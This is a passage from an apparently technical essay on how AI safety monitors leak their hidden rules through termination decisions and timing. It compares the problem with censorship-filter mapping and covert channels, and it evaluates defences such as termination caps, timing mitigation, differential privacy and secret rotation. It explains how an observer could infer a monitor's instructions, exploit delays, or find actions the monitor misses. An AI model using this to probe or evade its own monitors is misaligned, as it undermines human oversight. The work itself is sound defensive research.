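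An answer filter looks noisy to someone who controls only the question, even if it always treats the same text the same way, because the same question can produce different answers. Someone who gives a monitored agent a task would face similar noise, because the agent may choose different commands on different runs. The noise disappears for an observer who can submit the exact command or read it in a log.

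The filters also blocked different questions in different languages. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese but a largely different set in English, even though the questions had the same meaning. An observer who inferred a filter's rules in one of these languages would have predicted poorly what it blocked in the other.

These services also revealed more than one bit per question. Several sent the user's computer an explicit code for a content block, and DeepSeek and Qwen often sent nearly the whole answer before withdrawing it. A 2025 study of commercial AI guardrails more generally reported closely approximating their hidden rules from the systems' responses.

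### What each attempt cost

The table compares the systems whose secrets researchers set out to recover.

| System | Secret | Queries | Cost of being blocked | Changes to the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL servers, 1998 | One number of about 1,000 bits (for a 1,024-bit key) | 300,000 to 2 million | A new connection | None |
| China's firewall, 2007 | A word list of unknown length (122 terms found) | About 30,000 | About 90 seconds of disruption | Over 85% of terms replaced between 2014 and 2021 |
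| WeChat, 2019 | The combination that blocked a known article | About 35 on average | A ban after too many sensitive messages | Frequent additions and removals |
| Translation services, 2023 | Rule lists of unknown length (11,634 rules found) | Not reported | Rate limits on one service | 4% to 5% of Tencent's rules no longer active in follow-up tests |

The differences in the number of queries are explained by how uncertain the observer is about each answer, as the theory predicts, rather than by the size of the secret. The firewall study used about 250 tests for each term it found, seven times as many as Xiong and Knockel needed for a combination of words. Someone who starts with a blocked article can choose messages that are about equally likely to be allowed or blocked. Someone guessing at an unknown word list can expect nearly every message to be allowed, and Bleichenbacher's attacker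 can at first expect nearly every query to end in a closed connection.

The field results also agree with theory about noise and prior knowledge. Random errors made researchers repeat their tests but did not stop them from inferring the rules. A good list of candidates saved far more work, whether it came from statistics about related words or from rules found in other products.

The share of the rules that each censorship study recovered is unknown, because the true lists remained secret. A study may find thousands of rules and still miss most of the list, as the discovery about the word "search" suggests. Successful attempts are also more likely to be published than failures, so the published cases probably make filters look easier to map than they are on average.

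How fast the rules change matters only relative to how fast the observer works. The firewall's list would hardly have changed during the 42 hours of tests in 2007, but a copy from 2014 was mostly out of date by 2021. On WeChat, about three quarters of the combinations blocked around the Communist Party's 2017 congress were inactive a year later.

Field evidence is weakest on permanent termination, because all of these systems let the observer try again. The effect of a termination cap can still be calculated from their figures, and it differs greatly between systems. If an SSL server had shut down permanently after ten malformed messages, Bleichenbacher's attacker would have had about a 1 in 36,000 chance of seeing even one random message accepted.

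In the 2007 firewall study, banned terms caused about 160 resets in 30,000 tests. If the first reset had ended the study, the researchers would have learned one term after testing about 190 words on average, or perhaps none if the reset was a false alarm. A cap on blocks would have protected WeChat's rules less well. About half of the messages in an efficient search are blocked, but as with the hidden spending limit, an observer could trigger fewer blocks by sending many more messages that pass.

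An AI agent may get no second attempt after a monitor terminates it, so the methods that worked on these filters would be more useful to people who read the logs of many agents than to a single agent. The closest equivalents to a termination cap in these studies are WeChat's bans and the rate limits on Alibaba's translator. The rate limits stopped Ruo and colleagues from completing their largest test on Alibaba. WeChat's bans made research more expensive but didn't end it, because researchers could register new accounts.

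## What the evidence implies for the design of monitors

An operator can reduce a monitor's leakage in several ways, but each means losing some time, accuracy or information about the monitor's mistakes. To compare them, suppose a monitor makes 1,000 decisions a day, evenly spaced around the clock, and its instructions stay the same for 30 days. The operator restarts the agent immediately after each termination, and the observer sees every decision. Over 30 days, the decisions can carry at most 30,000 bits, ten times the rough estimate of the information in a 3,000-character prompt.

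In ordinary use, the monitor's decisions carry much less information. If it terminates 0.4% of actions, the rate at which Claude Code's classifier wrongly blocked harmless ones, its decisions can carry at most about 1,130 bits.

### Caps, slow restarts and new secrets

By the transcript count, a cap of ten terminations over the 30 days lowers the ceiling from 30,000 bits to 127, and a cap of one lowers it to 15. A cap of ten per day is much weaker because the count resets each day. It allows 78 bits a day, or about 2,300 in all.

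False terminations use up the cap too. At four a day, the example monitor would reach its cap of ten in two and a half days, even without an attacker. To have a 95% chance of lasting the full 30 days, it could wrongly terminate only about one action in 5,500, a rate 22 times lower than that of Claude Code's classifier. An attacker could also use up the cap on purpose, for instance by planting text on a web page that leads the agent to attempt something forbidden. Once the cap is reached, the operator would have to take the agent out of service, replace the monitor's secret or ask a person to make the decisions. A person who answers yes or no leaks information in the same way, unless the observer can no longer see the answers.

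Slow restarts limit how many terminations fit into a day. The example monitor makes a decision about every 86 seconds, so a one-minute restart would give no protection because it would end before the next decision. If a termination and restart take an hour, Shannon's equation gives a capacity of about 95 bits a day, or 2,900 over the 30 days. Leaving the agent off until the next day cuts this to 10 bits a day, or 300 in all.

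With four false terminations for every 1,000 decisions, one-hour restarts would keep the agent offline about 14% of the time. Restarting it only the next day would make it lose three quarters of its work, because it would make only about 245 decisions on an average day.

Replacing the secret can make bits that have already escaped useless, though it does not reduce the number that escape. If the operator wrote new instructions every day, an observer could learn at most 1,000 bits about any one version, even without a cap. This works only if the new version has little in common with the old. Rewording the instructions does not stop an observer who is mapping the boundary between what the monitor allows and what it terminates.

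Much of a monitor's policy has to stay the same. China's censors kept blocking terms about Tiananmen Square for years because the subject stayed sensitive, and a monitor that protects a shared branch this month will have to protect it next month. Operators can more easily change details such as an exact spending limit or the name of a decoy file. Every new version also needs testing, since a change in wording may unintentionally change what the monitor allows.

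### Releasing decisions at fixed times

These ceilings leave out timing. If each delay can carry ten bits, as in the earlier example of a ten-second window, the delays before 30,000 decisions could carry up to 300,000 more bits. A cap on terminations barely affects this figure, because delays before permissions can carry information too.

The simplest defence is to release every decision exactly ten seconds after the agent submits the action. If every check finishes in time, the delay carries no information. But every action then has to wait as long as the slowest check, so an agent that takes 1,000 actions a day spends nearly three hours waiting. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) adds that a program with a constant running time must either cut off long inputs or reveal an upper limit on their size. A monitor with a ten-second limit might have to judge a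 very long command without reading all of it.

Predictive mitigation adjusts the waiting time while the system runs. In *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010) placed a mitigator between a system and its observers. The mitigator predicts when each output will be ready and releases it at that time, holding any output that is ready early. If an output is late, the mitigator switches to a slower schedule, for example by doubling its prediction. Outputs that keep to the schedule reveal nothing through their timing, so an observer learns only the times at which the schedule changed.

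If the example monitor's mitigator starts with a prediction of one second and no check takes more than ten seconds, the prediction can double at most four times. Each doubling can happen at any of the 30,000 decisions or not at all, so there are at most 30,001⁴ patterns of delays, and the timing can carry about 59 bits over the 30 days instead of 300,000. If checks had no maximum length, the number of doublings could grow with the logarithm of the running time. The number of bits carried by the position of each doubling also grows with that logarithm, so total leakage could grow with its square.

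The drawback is that one slow check delays every later action. After a single nine-second check, each would wait 16 seconds, longer than under the fixed ten-second rule. *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) reduced this problem by letting predictions depend on any public information. A monitor could keep separate predictions for shell commands and web requests, since the agent already knows which it submitted.

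The poster *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* describes a test on a real web page that needed 49 requests to load. Each type of request could be late five times before other types' late responses also began to slow it down. With the requests grouped into two types, the page took almost three times as long to load. With seven types, it took about 30% longer, and the timing could leak at most 850 bits over 100,000 requests. Treating all 49 requests as separate types was no faster than using seven, and by the poster's formula it would allow about 5,000 bits. The delays are measurements, but the leakage limits are calculated.

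Rounding release times does not reliably close a timing channel. *Bucketing and information flow analysis for provable timing attack mitigation* (2020) shows that restricting a system's outputs to set times is generally not enough for security. Alfredo Metere, of the software company Enclawed, measured two approaches in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. Rounding the times at which an agent's messages went out left about a fifth of the timing channel open, while sending messages at a constant rate closed it.

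### The Pump

Carefully chosen random delays can also hide timing. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) considers a computer with low-level clearance that sends messages to one with high-level clearance. The high computer must acknowledge each message so that the low computer can resend any that go unacknowledged. But a malicious program on the high computer can leak secrets to the low one by varying how quickly it acknowledges messages.

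The Pump, designed at the US Naval Research Laboratory, sits between the two computers. It stores incoming messages in a buffer and sends the acknowledgements itself, each after a random delay. The average delay follows the high computer's recent average response time. To signal, the malicious program has to respond slowly enough to fill the buffer, which raises the average delay and slows its own channel. The random delays have no fixed maximum, because if they did, a program could signal without error by waiting longer than that maximum.

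Kang and Moskowitz calculated that the Pump cuts the channel's capacity to less than 1/*n* of its original value, where *n* is the number of messages the buffer can hold. With a buffer of 100 messages, less than 1% would remain. If nobody is signalling, the Pump barely reduces speed. They did not measure the leakage, and they offered a judgement rather than a proof for one of the three signalling strategies they considered.

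A monitor that approves actions in advance cannot use the Pump's whole design, because the Pump acknowledges a message before the high computer has processed it, and an agent must not run a command before the monitor has checked it. The Pump would suit a monitor that reviews actions afterwards. The agent could send a record of each action, get an acknowledgement from the Pump and carry on, while the monitor read the records at its own pace.

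### Late shutdowns and held actions

Delaying a decision can make a shutdown come too late. If the agent keeps working during a ten-second delay, it has ten more seconds to delete a branch or send out a file. The usual answer is to have the monitor hold the action until it releases its decision, as Metere's monitor can do with outgoing messages. The delay then slows the agent's work instead of reducing safety.

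This hides nothing unless the monitor holds every action for the same length of time. If permitted commands ran immediately and only forbidden ones waited, the agent would know from the wait that it was about to be terminated.

Holding actions does not help when the monitor sees them only after they happen, or when the danger comes from a program that is already running. It can also be unsafe if the agent controls something that needs a quick response, such as a vehicle's brakes. It also does not make it practical to terminate only after every hundredth decision, because the agent would have to submit 100 actions without seeing any of their results, and agents usually choose each command after reading the output of the last.

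### AboveThreshold

Flipping a monitor's decisions at random is a poor defence, because a 10% error rate less than doubles the number of queries an observer needs. Differential privacy, a mathematical standard for protecting personal data, is a more careful way to add noise. In its strictest form, changing one record in a database can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most *e*^ε, so a smaller ε means stronger protection.

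AboveThreshold, a differentially private algorithm, closely resembles a monitor that stops for good at its first termination. As *The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer, 2020) describes it, the algorithm holds a private database and a threshold *t*, and someone submits queries one at a time. The answer to each query is a number that changes by at most 1 when one record changes.

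1. At the start, the algorithm adds random noise to *t*.
2. For each query, it works out the answer and adds fresh noise.
3. If the noisy answer is below the noisy threshold, it reports "below" and waits for the next query. Otherwise, it reports "above" and halts.

The algorithm adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to the threshold and 4/ε to each answer. The privacy guarantee is the same ε however many times the algorithm reports "below" before it halts.

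Suppose an operator has 10,000 confidential reports of past incidents, and the monitor terminates an agent whose action resembles at least 500 of them. AboveThreshold would make it hard to tell whether any particular report was in the collection. The cost is accuracy. *Clustering Algorithms for the Centralized and Local Models* (2017) gives the error bound: with probability 1 − β, all of the first *k* answers are correct to within

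(8/ε) ln(2*k*/β)

For ε = 1, 1,000 decisions and β = 5%, the margin is about 85. The monitor might allow an action that resembles 584 reports or terminate an agent for one that resembles 416. The margin grows slowly with the number of decisions, reaching 112 after 30,000.

Allowing more terminations makes the monitor less accurate. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (2015) describes a version that halts after *c* positive answers, with an error that grows in proportion to *c*. With ten terminations, the margin of error would be wider than the threshold of 500. With a slightly weaker privacy guarantee, the error grows roughly with the square root of *c*.

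Kaplan and colleagues also proposed a version that continues after a positive answer but deletes any record that has contributed to a set number of them. The privacy loss then depends on how often a single record contributes, not on the total number of positive answers. In a safety monitor, this version would first delete the reports behind the most frequent terminations, so the monitor would gradually stop detecting the incidents it encountered most often.

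The mathematics behind this technique is well established. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) contains a machine-checked proof for queries fixed in advance, and *On Differentially Private Mechanisms for Linear Regression* (2026) still uses the technique. But the guarantee protects single records in a large collection where each record matters only a little. It suits a monitor's instructions poorly because one sentence in them can reverse a decision.

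An operator could treat the whole instruction text as one record, but the monitor would then have to behave almost identically whatever its instructions were. With ε = 1, if it terminated an action 95% of the time under instructions that forbade it, it would have to terminate the same action at least 86% of the time under instructions that allowed it. AboveThreshold also cannot hide a general rule that hundreds of reports support. AboveThreshold is therefore useful for protecting the people or companies in a monitor's data, but not the monitor's policy.

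The privacy guarantee for the algorithm's output does not cover the algorithm's running time. *Securing Unbounded Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (Ratliff and Vadhan, 2025) is part of the research on protecting both together.

### Detecting probes, restricting logs and erasing memory

An operator can also watch for repeated probing, as Mirage does for shared prompt caches. A simple rule would be to investigate any user whose agent causes ten terminations in a day. Suppose 1,000 honest users each make 1,000 checked actions a day. At a false termination rate of 0.4%, about eight of them (0.8%) would reach ten terminations by chance each day, and the operator would have to investigate them. The real number would probably be higher, because some people's ordinary work looks more suspicious than others'.

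An observer who knew the rule could stop at nine terminations and still receive up to 71 bits a day. Someone with several accounts could receive more. Detection works best against attacks that need thousands of terminations, such as rebuilding a classifier's weights.

Restricting who sees terminations can reduce leakage without changing any decision. If outsiders receive only the total number of terminations over the 30 days, they learn at most 15 bits, compared with 30,000 from the full log. The operator can restrict the full log to a small team. But users can't fix a problem if nobody explains it to them, and a false termination may go uncorrected if few people can see it. For much the same reason, Claude Code's refusals name the rule that the action matched.

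A developer might remove terminated runs from the training data to keep a new model from learning the monitor's boundary, but this closes only part of the channel. The remaining runs contain only actions the monitor allowed, so a model trained on them may still learn to stay within the boundary. To keep the boundary out of training altogether, the developer would have to collect data without the monitor's influence, perhaps in a sandbox where forbidden actions can do no harm.

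The last way to limit what observers accumulate is to keep nothing across restarts, as Lampson required of a confined program. After a termination, the operator must erase the agent's notes and working files so that the next copy starts from nothing. The operator must also undo any changes, such as a half-finished commit, to shared files that the agent could use as memory. This destroys useful work and some evidence of what went wrong, unless the operator saves a copy where no later agent can read it.

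### Agent designs that budget for leakage

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 treat some leakage as unavoidable and try to limit it. *AgenticOS*, mostly the work of Tencent researchers, would process an agent's external requests in batches at fixed time windows, pad outputs to fixed sizes, and limit how often the agent can make requests. The paper acknowledges that fixed windows may add delay. It describes a concept and reports no measurements, so how much these limits would reduce leakage is unknown.

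In AgenticOS, an agent must declare the functions it needs before it starts, and the system creates only those. This could reduce the number of decisions a monitor must make. If an agent cannot send email, the monitor never has to decide whether to allow an email. The agent can still tell that email is unavailable, but it cannot probe for the detailed rules about which emails would pass.

Metere's monitor tracks how much hidden information each destination may have received, against a budget in bits that refills at a set rate. The monitor estimates how much information a message could hide and deducts that amount from the destination's budget. A string of *n* characters in base64, a common way to write data as text, counts as up to 6*n* bits. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. The estimates are deliberately high, so a legitimate attachment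 can use up the budget.

Metere tested the monitor against programs that hid data in text, images, sound and message timing. With every defence active, the measured leakage through text and timing fell to zero. In the default mode, where several defences only record what they find, it fell by an average of 60%. Metere chose both the attacks and the defences, and the tests do not show how much of the reduction came from the ledger. An agent can always pass one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

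The same kind of accounting could work for terminations. At a termination rate of 0.4%, a termination carries about 8 bits and a permission about 0.006. An operator could deduct these amounts from a fixed budget and retire the monitor once too few bits remained for another termination. With a budget of *B* bits, at most 2ᴮ transcripts would be possible, regardless of who chose the queries. A 100-bit budget would last the example monitor about two and a half days of ordinary use, about as long as a cap of ten terminations would.

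CaMeL's designers discussed side channels when they introduced the system in 2025. A program could leak a private value by fetching a web page a number of times that depended on the value, because the page's owner could count the visits. The program could also stop with an error only when a private value was present. CaMeL has a stricter mode that treats everything inside a loop or branch as dependent on the condition that controls it. This catches more leaks but can block harmless work, and it does not cover the retry loop outside the interpreter that Garby and colleagues identified.

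The table compares the measures for the example monitor over 30 days. Each row starts from a monitor with no other protection.

| Measure | Effect on leakage | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of ten terminations | Decisions: 30,000 to 127 bits | Cap reached in 2.5 days at a 0.4% false termination rate | Proof |
| One-hour restarts | Decisions: 30,000 to 2,900 bits | Agent off 14% of the time | Calculation |
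| New secret every day | At most 1,000 bits about each version | Retesting; much of the policy cannot change | Calculation |
| Release after exactly ten seconds | Timing: 300,000 to 0 bits | Nearly three hours of waiting a day | Calculation; constant-rate sending tested |
| Predictive mitigation | Timing: 300,000 to 59 bits | One slow check delays later ones | Proof; delays measured on a web page |
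| AboveThreshold | Hides single records, not the policy | Wrong decisions near the threshold | Proof |
| Alarm at ten terminations a day | Up to 71 bits a day without an alarm | 0.8% of honest users flagged daily | Calculation |
| Publishing only a 30-day total | Outsiders: 30,000 to 15 bits | Slower discovery of mistakes | Calculation |
| No memory across restarts | Agent keeps nothing from earlier runs | Lost work and evidence | Reasoning |

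### Should the instructions be secret at all?

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the equipment. Only the key should have to be secret, because it is easy to change. On this view, operators should build monitors that still work even if their instructions are public.

The leakage figures support this argument. Even the strict cap of ten terminations allows 127 bits to leak, and 20 bits are enough to identify one of a million templates. A small leakage budget can also be too large if, as Schroeder de Witt argued, one well-chosen fact causes most of the harm. Public instructions also let users avoid accidental terminations, let outsiders point out mistakes, and remove the need for operators to hide the reason for a termination.

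One of Metere's tests shows how a defence can depend on secrecy. To destroy data hidden in images, the monitor reduced the number of possible values for each colour. At seven bits per colour, an attacker who used the lowest of the original eight bits did no better than guessing. But an attacker who knew about the defence moved the data up one bit and recovered all of it. Metere therefore chose six bits, which stopped both attackers, but acknowledged that moving the data up one more bit would defeat this defence too.

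One argument for secrecy is that monitors built on language models are much less reliable than good ciphers. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions, even though nobody in that test was trying to deceive it. An attacker with the full instructions and a similar model could search privately for actions the monitor would miss, and the operator would see nothing until the attack. Without the instructions, the attacker has to do more of the searching on the real monitor, where each failure may end the run or raise an alarm. Some defences, such as decoy passwords, also work only if attackers don't know about them.

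An operator can combine the two approaches by publishing the policy and keeping secret only what is random and easy to replace. A decoy password with 128 random bits is practically impossible to guess, and the operator can change it after someone is caught using it. The operator can also choose at random which permitted actions a person will review later. If each choice is independent, past choices do not help anyone predict the next one.

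This still leaves the monitor's mistakes, which are systematic and hard to replace. An operator can find out how much a monitor depends on secrecy by giving testers its full instructions and asking them to get forbidden actions past it in a sandbox. If they usually fail, the limits on leakage are an extra layer of protection, but if they usually succeed, the monitor is safe only while its instructions stay hidden. If those instructions came from a list of a million known templates, an observer could identify them in as few as 21 decisions, even under a cap of ten terminations.
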